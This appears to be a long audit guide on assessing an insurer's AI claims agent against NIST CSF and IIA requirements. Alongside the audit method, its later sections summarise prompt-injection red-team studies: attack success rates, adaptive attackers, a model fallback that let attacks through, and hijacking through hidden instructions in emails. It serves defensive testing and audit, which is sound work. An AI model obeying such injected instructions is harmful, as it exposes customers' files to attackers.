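| Controls C: monitoring of new threats | ID.RA-02 to ID.RA-04 | Staff follow new attacks on AI |
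| Controls D: security over the life of all IT assets | ID.AM, PR.PS-03, ID.RA-09, DE.CM-09 | The inventory covers the agent from purchase to retirement |
| Controls E: configuration, encryption, patching, access and software development | PR.PS, PR.DS, DE.CM-03 | IT restricts the agent's settings and permissions |
| Controls F: network controls | PR.IR, DE.CM-01 | The agent can reach only the networks it needs |
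| Controls G: email, browsers, messaging and file sharing | PR.DS, PR.IR | Safeguards cover the mailbox the agent reads |

All 17 can apply to an AI system, but Controls D applies most clearly. It covers all IT assets, including software and vendor services, so it covers the claims agent whether or not anyone classifies the agent as AI. The user guide mentions AI only once, under Controls C, as an example of an emerging technology whose threats an organisation might assess, so an auditor who searched the guide only for "artificial intelligence" would miss most of the relevant material.

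In the mapping, Controls E includes user access management, but its CSF references omit PR.AA, the Category for identities and access. The mapping covers PR.AA only through Controls A, which refers to the whole Protect Function. An auditor who followed the references for Controls E could therefore check the agent's configuration and encryption but miss PR.AA-05, the outcome on permissions.

The Topical Requirement is also weak on harm that involves no attacker. The IIA describes it as focused on the external perimeter, which organisations secure against unauthorised users and malicious threats. Auditors should add this type of harm to the scope themselves, as with the draft Cyber AI Profile.

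An organisation can also meet many of the requirements just by establishing a process. An auditor could report that a process for access management exists even if an AI agent has access to every customer's file. The IIA calls the requirements a minimum baseline, and they are clearly only a minimum for AI agents.

Auditors do not have to use the CSF, because the IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?* allows any framework that demonstrably covers the applicable requirements. They can also rely on a NIST-based audit by another assurance provider if they document this and judge the evidence sufficient.

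A second Topical Requirement, on third parties, took effect on 15 September 2026, according to IIA Switzerland's *Topical Requirements* (2026). It will often apply alongside the first, because many organisations buy their AI models from suppliers.

### The inventory

The Topical Requirement lists what to assess, and the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) describe how to carry out an audit. The steps overlap in practice, and auditors may have to return to an earlier one when they learn something new.

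The steps below follow the invented insurer from the earlier examples. Its claims agent proposes payments, and an adjuster has to check the documents and approve each payment before the money leaves. The audit takes place in October 2026 and covers April to September, when the insurer made 12,000 payments through the agent.

The auditor starts with IT's inventory, which lists four AI systems. To check that they exist as described, the auditor can go from the list to the systems. This will not reveal anything missing from the list, so the auditor also has to work in the opposite direction, starting from records that IT did not compile for the inventory:

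- expense claims and card payments for AI subscriptions
- network records of connections to known AI services
- active service accounts and access keys, including those for test systems
- suppliers' notices about new AI features in existing software
- interviews with staff, who are more likely to be open if the purpose is not to punish them.

At the insurer, this search finds three more systems. The first is a meeting transcription tool that two claims managers pay for by company card. The second is an AI search feature that a supplier has added to the document archive. The third is a copy of the claims agent from last year's pilot, and this copy is still running and has working credentials. The auditor tells IT about the copy the same day, because the standards provide for communicating urgent matters immediately.

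### Scope and criteria

The scope sets out the systems, processes, locations and period that the audit covers. Here it includes the agent, its account, the mailbox, the customer database, the link to the payment system, the pilot copy and the supplier's contract. It excludes the fairness of claims decisions, which would need a different audit.

Internal auditors set the scope of an assurance engagement. If they cannot get the staff, data or access they need, the IIA requires them to discuss the limitation with management. If that does not resolve it, the head of internal audit must take it to the board. In this case, the supplier refuses to give access to its training data, so the auditor cannot check that data for poisoning and must state this in the report.

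An audit department that lacks the expertise to test the agent may hire outside specialists, but the IIA still holds the head of internal audit responsible for meeting the Topical Requirement.

Next, the auditor needs criteria. The standards require auditors to use management's own criteria if these are adequate, and otherwise to identify better ones in discussion with management or the board. The insurer's policy says that AI systems should have "appropriate" access. Almost any set of permissions could meet that description. After discussion, the auditor and management agree on a criterion for PR.AA-05 with two parts:

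1. The agent can open only the file of the claim it is processing.
2. A named adjuster checks the claim documents and approves every payment before it leaves.

For containment (RS.MI-01), they keep the insurer's earlier target of fifteen minutes at any time of day. The auditor records these criteria before testing begins, which makes it harder to dispute the standard after seeing the results.

### The target profile

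The CSF's Tiers do not score individual outcomes, so organisations often make their own scale. The insurer and the auditor use one that depends on the available evidence:

- 0: no safeguard exists
- 1: a safeguard exists, but it would not meet the criterion even if everyone followed it
- 2: the design is adequate, but nobody has shown that it works consistently
- 3: tests show that the safeguard worked throughout the period
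- 4: it has also withstood a realistic attack test or exercise.

They choose six outcomes. The target is 4 for permissions and containment, because failures there could expose many customers at once, and 3 for the other four.

Management proposes the targets and the auditor challenges them. For example, IT first suggests a target of 2 for containment because night cover is expensive, but the auditor objects that this would leave the procedure untested.

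### What counts as evidence

Under the standards, evidence must be relevant, reliable and sufficient. It is more reliable when auditors obtain it directly or from an independent source, and when a second source supports it. It is sufficient when another competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion.

The main evidence for the claims agent comes from five sources. A tool call (second row) is a request the agent makes to another system, for instance to open a file or send an email.

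| Evidence | What an auditor can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions of the agent's account | Which files and functions the agent can reach | An export covers only one moment, so the auditor also needs records of changes |
| Prompt and tool-call logs | What the agent received and what it did next | Entries may be incomplete, or an administrator may be able to edit them |
| Records of model versions and settings | Which model the agent used on a given day, and whether anyone tested it first | The supplier may change a model without changing its name |
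| Supplier's contract and assurance reports | Duties to report incidents, keep logs and announce changes, and an outside auditor's view of the supplier's controls | The report may leave out the AI service or end before the audit period |
| Approval records | Who approved each payment, and when | A click does not prove that the adjuster read anything |

The auditor should export the permissions directly instead of accepting a screenshot from IT. Asking the agent which files it can open provides much weaker evidence than a screenshot, because a language model can generate a plausible but false answer. An agent's written explanation of why it did something is unreliable for the same reason. The tool-call log is better evidence of what happened, provided that the agent's user account cannot alter it.

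AI tests are harder to repeat than tests of ordinary software because the same prompt may produce different outputs even if nobody has changed the model. The auditor should therefore run each test several times and record the exact prompt, model version, settings and date. If the supplier later withdraws that version, nobody will be able to repeat the test exactly, but a reviewer can still see what the auditor did.

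Prompt logs also contain customers' personal data, sometimes including medical details from injury claims. The auditor should take only the entries needed for the test and protect them as carefully as the original files.

### Testing the design

Auditors usually test a control's design first, because there is little point in checking whether the organisation followed a practice consistently for six months if the practice itself is not good enough. The IIA likewise suggests assessing the design of controls over the most significant risks to decide which to test further.

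To check file access, the auditor exports the permissions of the agent's account and finds that it has the same role as a human adjuster. That role can open all 310,000 customer files. NIST's assessment procedures recommend combining documents, interviews and a practical test, so the auditor then confirms the access in a copy of the live system. While the agent's account is processing one claim, the auditor uses it to request 20 unrelated files, and all 20 open.

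This safeguard fails on design. Sampling would add nothing, because the permissions are the same for every claim.

Containment also fails on design because the insurer has not yet closed the gap between four hours and fifteen minutes. The auditor can establish this from the written procedure, without an exercise.

Payment approval passes because the payment system does not release money until an adjuster enters an approval, and the agent's account cannot enter one. Adjusters also have to write a short note on which documents they checked. Whether they do this properly is a question about how the control operates in practice.

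### Testing operation, and why 45 items can be enough

When records are digital, auditors can often check every item to test whether a control is operating. At the insurer, software matches all 12,000 payments to approvals in a few minutes and finds no approvals missing. Somebody still has to read the files to see whether each adjuster checked the right documents, because software cannot do this reliably, and reading all 12,000 would take far too long.

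GAO (2026) provides sample sizes for this situation in its financial audit manual. The arithmetic applies to any control, including a cybersecurity control, that people either follow or fail to follow on a countable number of occasions. If the auditor expects no failures, a random sample of 45 is enough. If all 45 pass, the auditor can be 90% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%.

To see why, suppose that adjusters fail to check the documents properly for a fraction *p* of all payments. The probability that one randomly chosen payment passes is 1 − *p*. The probability that all 45 pass is:

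(1 − *p*)^45

If the failure rate is 5%, this is 0.95^45, or about 0.099. A clean sample would therefore occur just under 10% of the time, and less often still if the failure rate were higher. With 44 items the probability would be about 0.105, which is slightly too high. The exact limit for a clean sample of 45 comes from setting the probability to 10%:

*p* = 1 − 0.10^(1/45) ≈ 0.0499, or just under 5%

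The same reasoning gives the sample size for any confidence level and tolerable failure rate, as long as the auditor finds no failures:

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

For 90% and 5%, this is 44.9, which rounds up to 45. GAO gives 32 items for 80% confidence and 58 for 95%. (The formula gives 59 for the last case, because 58 items provide 94.9%.)

"90% confidence" means that if auditors used this method on many controls with failure rates of 5% or more, they would wrongly accept at most about one in ten. It does not mean that this particular control has a 90% chance of being sound.

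The result also depends on several conditions:

- The auditor must define the population and what counts as a failure before drawing the sample. Here, a failure is a payment for which the adjuster's note is missing, or does not match the documents in the file.
- The list of payments must be complete, and the selection must be random. If the claims manager picks 45 good files, the calculation is worthless.
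- GAO's figures assume a population of more than 5,000. The effect of a smaller population is usually small unless the sample is more than a tenth of it.
- If the auditor cannot test an item in any way, for instance because the log is missing, it counts as a failure. If the test does not apply to an item, such as a payment that the insurer properly cancelled, the auditor replaces it.

Auditors who expect an occasional failure can start with a larger sample. GAO accepts one failure in 78 items or two in 105. A sample of 45 takes less work to test, but it often leads auditors to reject acceptable controls. If the true failure rate is 2%, there is about a 60% chance that a sample of 45 contains at least one failure.

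GAO tells auditors not to use the original tables to evaluate a sample they have enlarged. If an auditor finds one failure in 45 items, tests another 33 and applies the rule for 78, which allows one failure, the control gets a second chance to pass. This raises the risk of accepting a control that fails 5% of the time from about 10% to about 14%.

At the insurer, all 45 payments pass. This is a good result, but the failure rate could still be just under 5%, which would mean almost 600 badly checked payments in six months. If management could tolerate only 1%, the auditor would need a sample of 230 payments with no failures.

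Random sampling is also a poor way to look for attacks. If three of the 12,000 claims contained hidden instructions, a sample of 45 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. Auditors can learn about adjusters' habits from a clean sample, but almost nothing about whether the agent would obey an attacker, so they need separate attack tests.

GAO recommends separate samples for different locations if their controls are not parts of one system, and the same logic applies to model versions. If the supplier replaced the model on 1 August, for example, the auditor can still treat the adjusters' checks as one population, because the procedure stayed the same. But to test the agent's own outputs, the auditor should treat the payments before and after that date as separate populations.

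### Rating the gaps

The auditor can now score all six outcomes. The table includes the scores the insurer's security office gave itself in its draft Current Profile.

| Outcome | Auditor's finding | Insurer's own score | Auditor's score | Target | Gap | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access permissions (PR.AA-05) | Payment approval works, but the agent can open every customer's file | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
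| Containment (RS.MI-01) | Up to four hours, on working days only | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Software inventory (ID.AM-02) | Adequate procedure, but three AI systems missing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Supplier risk (GV.SC-07) | Staff carried out the planned reviews | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |
| Monitoring of software (DE.CM-09) | Staff reviewed the agent's alerts throughout the period | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |
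| Authentication (PR.AA-03) | Withstood an attack test in May | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | None |

PR.AA-05 gets a 1 even though one of its two safeguards, payment approval, passed every test. Payment approval does not protect customers' files, so the outcome gets the lower of the two safeguards' scores.

The gaps in permissions and containment are equal. Permissions come first because an attacker could copy many files in less than fifteen minutes, so faster containment would not solve the problem. Restricting the agent's role is also quicker than arranging night cover.

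Boards like a single number, but an average can hide a serious weakness. The auditor's scores for this insurer average 2.3 against a target of 3.3, which looks like a moderate shortfall, even though the insurer could lose its whole customer database on a Saturday. Another insurer could also average 2.3 by scoring exactly one point below target on every outcome, with 3 for permissions and containment and 2 for the rest. That second insurer has shown that its agent can open only the relevant file and that the insurer can stop it quickly, though some work remains in other areas.

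The average hides this difference because a high score in one area offsets a low score in another, which doesn't happen in an attack. The first insurer's excellent authentication gives no protection against a hidden instruction in an email, because the agent has already logged in. The insurer could also raise its average to 2.8 by completing the inventory and improving supplier reviews and monitoring by one point each, but the agent would still have access to every file.

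The numbers are not well suited to averaging in any case, because they only rank levels of evidence. The step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

It is better to show each score and agree in advance that certain failures limit the overall rating. One possible scale, from the IIA, is satisfactory, partially satisfactory, needs improvement and unsatisfactory. At this insurer, the rule is that two critical outcomes scoring below 2 make the overall rating unsatisfactory. Some managers will find this harsh after so many good results, and the report should mention those too.

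### The report and the follow-up

The final report must contain the audit's objectives, scope, findings, conclusions and any limitations. It must also name who is responsible for each action and give a date. The finding on permissions could read as follows:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The claims agent can open only the file of the claim it is processing (agreed standard for PR.AA-05). |
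| Condition | On 14 October 2026, the agent's account opened all 20 unrelated customer files that the auditor requested in a copy of the live system. The account's role gives it access to all 310,000 files. |
| Cause | IT gave the agent the adjusters' role to save time during the pilot. The launch checklist does not include a review of permissions, and nobody owns the agent's account. |
| Effect | A hidden instruction in a single email could expose any customer's file. IT may need four hours to disable the account, and has no cover outside working days. |
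| Recommendation | The head of claims systems should limit the agent's access to the current claim by 30 November 2026. The chief information security officer should assign an owner to every agent account and add a permissions review to the launch checklist by 31 January 2027. |

The cause should explain why the agent has too many permissions. If it only repeats the condition, IT could correct this one account and then make the same mistake with the next agent. The IIA expects auditors to work with management on root causes, since managers may understand them better. If they still disagree about the finding, the auditor does not have to change it without a valid reason, and the report may include both positions.

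The standards also allow different versions of a report for different readers. This is useful in cybersecurity because a report with full details of an open weakness could help an attacker. The board, for example, needs to know that the agent can reach every customer's file, but not the name of the account.

Internal audit must confirm that management has carried out the actions. A closed ticket or a new policy is weak evidence, so for this finding the auditor should request another 20 unrelated files and check that none of them open. If management misses the deadline, the auditor must obtain an explanation, and the head of internal audit must decide whether senior management has in effect accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates.

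A successful retest can go out of date quickly. If IT connects the agent to a new database in February, the restriction may not apply there. The insurer should repeat the test whenever somebody changes the agent's model, tools or permissions, without waiting for the next audit.

### Using AI to prepare the assessment

The insurer's own scores came from a draft Profile that the security office had produced with an AI tool. NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026) describes three use cases for this kind of work: comparing policies with the Govern Function, drafting a Current Profile and drafting a Target Profile. NIST released the guide as a draft on 19 August and took comments until 15 October.

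Each use case comes with a prompt that specifies the context, objective, style, tone, audience and form of the response. NIST supplies the records of a fictional bank so readers can try the prompts without uploading their own documents. For a Current Profile, the user provides policies, earlier audits, scan results and notes from staff interviews. The AI tool then fills in a policies column and a practices column for every CSF outcome. The prompt contains instructions to cite sources, invent nothing and state when the sources do not cover an outcome.

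The most useful part for an auditor is a closing note on assumptions and gaps in the evidence. It should list the outcomes for which the sources provided little or no evidence, and any descriptions of a practice that rest "on documented process rather than observed practice". An auditor can use that list as a first draft of the test plan. At the insurer, the list should have included PR.AA-05, because the security office's evidence was a policy and an interview, with no test.

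The ratings are less reliable. The prompt calls for a label of "strength", "partial" or "gap" wherever the interviews give some indication, so an administrator's confident answer could become a "strength" in the Profile. This is how the insurer gave permissions a 3 when the correct score was 1.

A similar problem arises in the Target Profile when the organisation's documents set no target for an outcome. The AI tool then applies best practice and lists the outcome in its closing note, so the target may look like management's decision when no manager has made one. The auditor should find out who approved such a target before using it as a criterion.

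Besides human review, NIST suggests comparing the results of several AI tools, which may catch invented facts or careless mistakes. But if two tools read the same outdated policy, they will probably make the same error, so their agreement is not independent evidence. NIST says its examples are not "prescriptive assessment or assurance methodologies".

ComplexDiscovery's *NIST wants comment on AI-drafted CSF profiles* finds NIST's draft guide careful about the quality of the analysis but much weaker on the origin of the records. The guide covers which source supports which outcome, but not who created a record, when, or under whose supervision. ComplexDiscovery recommends keeping the prompt, the input documents and the model's name with the finished Profile. It also recommends that reviewers state what they verified, since a signature may only mean that they read the document. Both suggestions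 would help an auditor who has to repeat the work.

The AI tool also creates security risks. Penetration test reports, risk registers and interview notes together reveal the insurer's weaknesses, so staff should upload them only to a suitably protected system. A supplier's document could contain hidden instructions that make the tool describe the supplier's controls too favourably. The tool therefore belongs in the inventory of AI systems, along with the claims agent.

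Auditors also use AI in their own work. According to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026), a guide from August offers prompts for planning, testing, reporting and analysis. The IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors* (2026) includes a request for ten procedures to test a payment control. This use is reasonable because an auditor can judge each suggestion before using it. Letting an AI tool decide whether the 45 adjusters' notes match the claim documents would be much riskier, unless the auditor first checked the tool's accuracy on files a person had already read.

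## Attack tests and response exercises

On the insurer's scale, a safeguard scores 4 only if it has withstood a realistic attack test or exercise. Documents and samples are not enough for that score because they describe ordinary conditions, whereas attackers look for conditions nobody planned for. The insurer may have a sound policy on shutting down its claims agent, and every payment in the auditor's sample may have a proper approval, but an email could still get the agent to send a customer's medical file to a stranger.

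There are two main kinds of live test. In an attack test, or red-team test, specialists try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. In a response exercise, the organisation's own staff deal with a simulated incident. Suppose the insurer has now narrowed the agent's permissions and arranged night cover, and wants to test both.

### Planning an attack test

There is no generally accepted specification for red-team tests of AI. More than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked writing a specification as the second most cost-effective priority in the field, and incident response playbooks as the third. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells red-team tests, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Until a specification exists, the organisation and its testers have to settle the authorisation,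 scope, attacker model, success criteria and retest themselves.

Before testing starts, someone with authority over the systems should sign a document that names the testers, dates, targets and permitted methods, because attacking a system without permission may be a crime. The supplier of the model and any cloud host may also have to agree, since the attacks pass through their services. The document should name a contact who can halt the test at any hour, and explain what the testers should do if they find real customer data. Somebody should also check the network limits before the first attempt, especially if the testers use AI agents, because Anthropic has had incidents in which test machines were unexpectedly online.

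An attack test should cover the whole system as it runs, because results for a model in one setting may not apply in another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

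A single product may contain more than one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that certain requests trigger a filter and go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test, every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Testers who had switched off this fallback would have reported no successful attacks, but for a system that no customer uses. Settings can also be mislabelled. Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the test, found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering. The insurer should therefore record every model version, setting, filter, tool and permission in the tested system.

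The attacker model is a description of what the attacker knows, what they can change and how many attempts they get. For example, in the public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. They could read the agent's conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for, but they did not see full descriptions of the agent's tools. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind rather than an estimate of how often they happen.

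The insurer could use two attacker models. In the first, which is closer to everyday fraud, an outsider has 50 attempts and can only send emails and attachments. In the second, the attacker also has a copy of the agent's instructions and a much larger budget, to test how much protection remains if the instructions leak.

Success criteria should refer to actions, and the parties should agree on them before testing. In the competition, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios an AI judge also checked whether the agent's final answer hid it from the user. Concealment matters at the insurer because adjusters may read the agent's summary of a claim but not its log. An attack there could count as a success if:

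- the agent's account opens a file from another claim
- customer data goes to an address that has no connection with the claim
- an adjuster approves a payment that the attacker has altered.

The testers should also record whether monitoring raised an alarm and whether the agent still completed its legitimate work. An agent that abandons every claim containing an odd sentence would score very well on security but leave legitimate claims unprocessed.

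The parties also have to agree on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack and see how the agent reacted before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so an auditor can learn very little from a success rate without knowing its denominator.

Finally, the plan should set a date for the retest. Once IT has fixed the weaknesses, the testers repeat each successful attack several times, then try new attacks to get around the fixes. Repeating the old attacks alone would show only that IT had dealt with those examples.

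### How often attacks succeed

In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed the problem with relying on old attacks in tests. CAISI tested agents based on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers developed new attacks on some tasks in a simulated office and tried them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest known attack. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know a target in detail.

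The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed was much larger, with 464 participants making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks when the competition ended. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An insurer that switches to a cheaper, less robust model should therefore expect some previously unsuccessful attacks to work.

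Gray Swan has repeated the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026. Developers have learned from these rounds. On a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from the 2026 competitions, Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 1.0% of the time when the attacker had 15.

Results are much worse when the attacker can adapt. Anthropic also reports tests in which Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its failures, attacked Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With Anthropic's injection safeguards on, one version of Shade succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. A stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 36. Anthropic stresses that this attacker had unusual advantages, since it had trained on the same 40 scenarios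 and could fail repeatedly without being blocked. Still, someone could accurately quote either 1.0% or 36 out of 40 as a test result for Fable 5.1.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) varied the attacker's ability more systematically. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, built 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent take an action unrelated to its task. Sixteen AI agents worked together on each attack and shared what they learned, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. For three of the target models, the table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the model resisted the attack.

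| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

A test with the weaker attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally places around its models. The unrelated actions were also mostly harmless, so a model's caution about causing damage gave little protection. The results measure the models' own resistance to unwanted instructions, and a complete system should do better. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual defences on, a version of the same method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with 2 of 80 for an older public tool.

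Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should probably not rely only on hardening the model. This is another reason for the insurer to keep the agent's permissions narrow.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts against the insurer's agent and all of them fail. The true success rate may still be above zero. The calculation for the 45 payments applies here too, with 95% confidence in place of 90%. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the upper bound on the success rate *p* after *n* failed attempts is:

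*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 300 clean attempts, the upper bound is therefore about 1%.

A 1% success rate sounds low, but attackers can try again. The probability of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. So even if 300 test attacks fail, an attacker who sends 100 emails could still have a better-than-even chance of defeating the system. To be 95% confident that this attacker's chance is below 5%, the testers would need about 5,800 attempts without a single success.

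Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true of real attacks. The next table compares the observed success rates after repeated attempts with the rates expected if attempts were independent. Its first two rows use Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, as given in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
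|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Five harmful tasks, January 2025 (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Fable 5.1 with safeguards, earlier Shade (Anthropic) | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |

The observed rates are lower, probably because attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so extra attempts mostly repeat earlier successes. An auditor should therefore ask for results by scenario. CAISI's average of 57%, for instance, covered tasks as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program.

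An adaptive attacker causes a more serious problem, because each failure may improve the next attempt. In Kurakin and colleagues' main comparison, the weaker attacker made 150 attempts in each of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon without success. The 3/*n* rule, applied to those 15,000 attempts, gives an upper bound of 0.02% on the success rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would break about 3 of the 100 scenarios in 150 attempts each. The strongest attacker broke 13, then another 21 with the rest of its budget, when a constant rate would have given about 13 more. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the attacker was learning. The upper bound was valid only for the weaker attacker, whose attempts it was calculated from.

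Automated tools can also inflate *n*. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attacked a small model with two tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the version trained on the larger set in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks.

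If the insurer's 300 attempts were rewordings of ten techniques, it would be safer to set *n* to 10, which gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of similar techniques that would work. The same caution applies to Anthropic's system card, in which Fable 5.1, with its strongest safeguards on, withstood ten attempts in each of 110 web-browsing scenarios. Counting 1,100 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.3%, while counting 110 scenarios gives 2.7%. The second is more defensible, though it still covers only attacks like those in the test, which the testers had developed against an older model.

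### Tabletop exercises

Attack tests show little about what people will do once an attack has succeeded. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would manage an incident talk through a simulated one, without touching live systems. A facilitator releases new information at set times, and the participants decide how to respond based on what they know so far.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI incidents on 13 June 2024. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft facility in Virginia responding to a simulated incident in an AI-enabled system. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.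 CISA wanted to learn how organisations should share information and work together when an incident goes beyond conventional cybersecurity. The exercises gave participants useful practice but did not test whether any one company could switch off its own AI agent.

The insurer can use the same format on a smaller scale. It needs an incident manager, the IT administrator on call, the head of claims, a lawyer, a press officer and an executive who can authorise a shutdown. Someone should play the model's supplier, or better still, the supplier should send the person who would actually answer the phone. The auditor observes and records times without advising the participants. The exercise might run as follows, starting at nine on a simulated Saturday evening:

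| Minute | New information | Decision | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent has sent 40 emails to an unfamiliar address, all within its permissions | Is this an incident, and who declares it? | Time to declaration |
| 10 | A storm has brought in 3,000 claims, and the head of claims wants the agent to keep running | Stop the agent, restrict it or leave it on? | Time until someone with authority decides |
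| 25 | The supplier changed the model on Friday and does not know whether this is relevant | What evidence must staff save, and what should they ask the supplier for? | Whether they save the logs before changing anything |
| 45 | A journalist has a customer's medical letter | Whom must the insurer inform, and what can it say? | Whether staff identify the right duties and deadlines |
| 70 | IT proposes to restart the agent with the previous model | What must IT show first? | Whether anyone asks for a test |

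The second event is probably the most valuable. Nearly everyone agrees in advance that IT should stop a compromised agent, but the decision is harder when thousands of customers are waiting and the evidence is ambiguous. If the participants spend twenty minutes working out who has the authority to decide, the insurer has already missed its fifteen-minute target.

In a tabletop exercise, people can say they would disable the agent's account without being able to do it. The insurer should therefore add a timed drill in which the administrator on call disables the account in a copy of the live system, preferably at night and without warning. The auditor should start timing at the alert, since the time taken to reach the administrator counts towards containment.

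### Threat-led tests in finance

Some financial firms must undergo tests that combine a realistic attack with the defenders' real response. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires firms that the authorities select for their importance and risk to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. These firms can include large insurers. In the UK, the Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014.

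The test begins with research into which groups are likely to attack the firm and how. A red team then uses those methods against live systems that support critical functions, for at least twelve weeks under the EU rules. Only a small control team at the firm knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion. Afterwards, the red team and the security staff go through the attack together to see what the staff missed. The authority then confirms that the test met the legal requirements, which it can do even if the red team reached all its targets.

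Threat-led tests provide stronger evidence than a tabletop exercise because they use real systems and staff have not prepared for the day. But they are expensive, and an AI system can change a lot in the three years that may pass between tests. A firm may also leave its AI agent out of the test if the agent does not support a critical function. The insurer could adopt the most useful features of these tests at lower cost by basing its own attack test on recent incidents and telling only a few people when it will take place.

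### Audit conclusions and model updates

An auditor should conclude only what the test showed. For the insurer, the conclusion might read: "In January 2027, outside testers who knew the agent's instructions tried 300 times, using 40 techniques, to make it open another customer's file. None of the attempts succeeded, and monitoring detected 270 of them." No number of failed attempts would justify concluding that the agent is secure against prompt injection. The auditor should also tell the board which model versions the testers attacked.

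A model update can make such a conclusion out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced new versions on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so an insurer that tests once a year could run several versions between tests. Newer models are also not always more robust. Without injection safeguards, Fable 5.1 failed in 31 of the 40 coding scenarios against the earlier version of Shade, while Claude Sonnet 5, an older model, failed in 7. The difference came almost entirely from the fallback to Opus 4.8.

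The insurer does not have to repeat everything after each update:

| Test | What the auditor may conclude | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | The tested version resists these attacks | Repeat in full, automatically if possible |
| Adaptive attack test | How far attackers with the stated knowledge, tools and budget got | Repeat with new attacks before the agent handles sensitive work |
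| Test of the agent's permissions | The account cannot open other files, whatever the model does | Repeat briefly, in case the update changed an account or tool |
| Tabletop exercise | These people made sound decisions in this scenario | Repeat only if roles, suppliers or response steps have changed |
| Timed drill | Staff can stop the agent, or restore an earlier version, within the measured time | Repeat the restoration, and the shutdown if accounts or keys have changed |
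| Threat-led test | Whether realistic attackers reached critical functions and whether staff noticed | Keep the normal schedule, but run a separate attack test on the new model |

This works only if the insurer knows that the model has changed. Its contract with the supplier should require advance notice of updates, including changes to fallback models and filters, and preferably let the insurer stay on the old version until the tests are complete. If the supplier will not agree, the insurer can run the fixed set of attacks every week and investigate any sudden change in the results.

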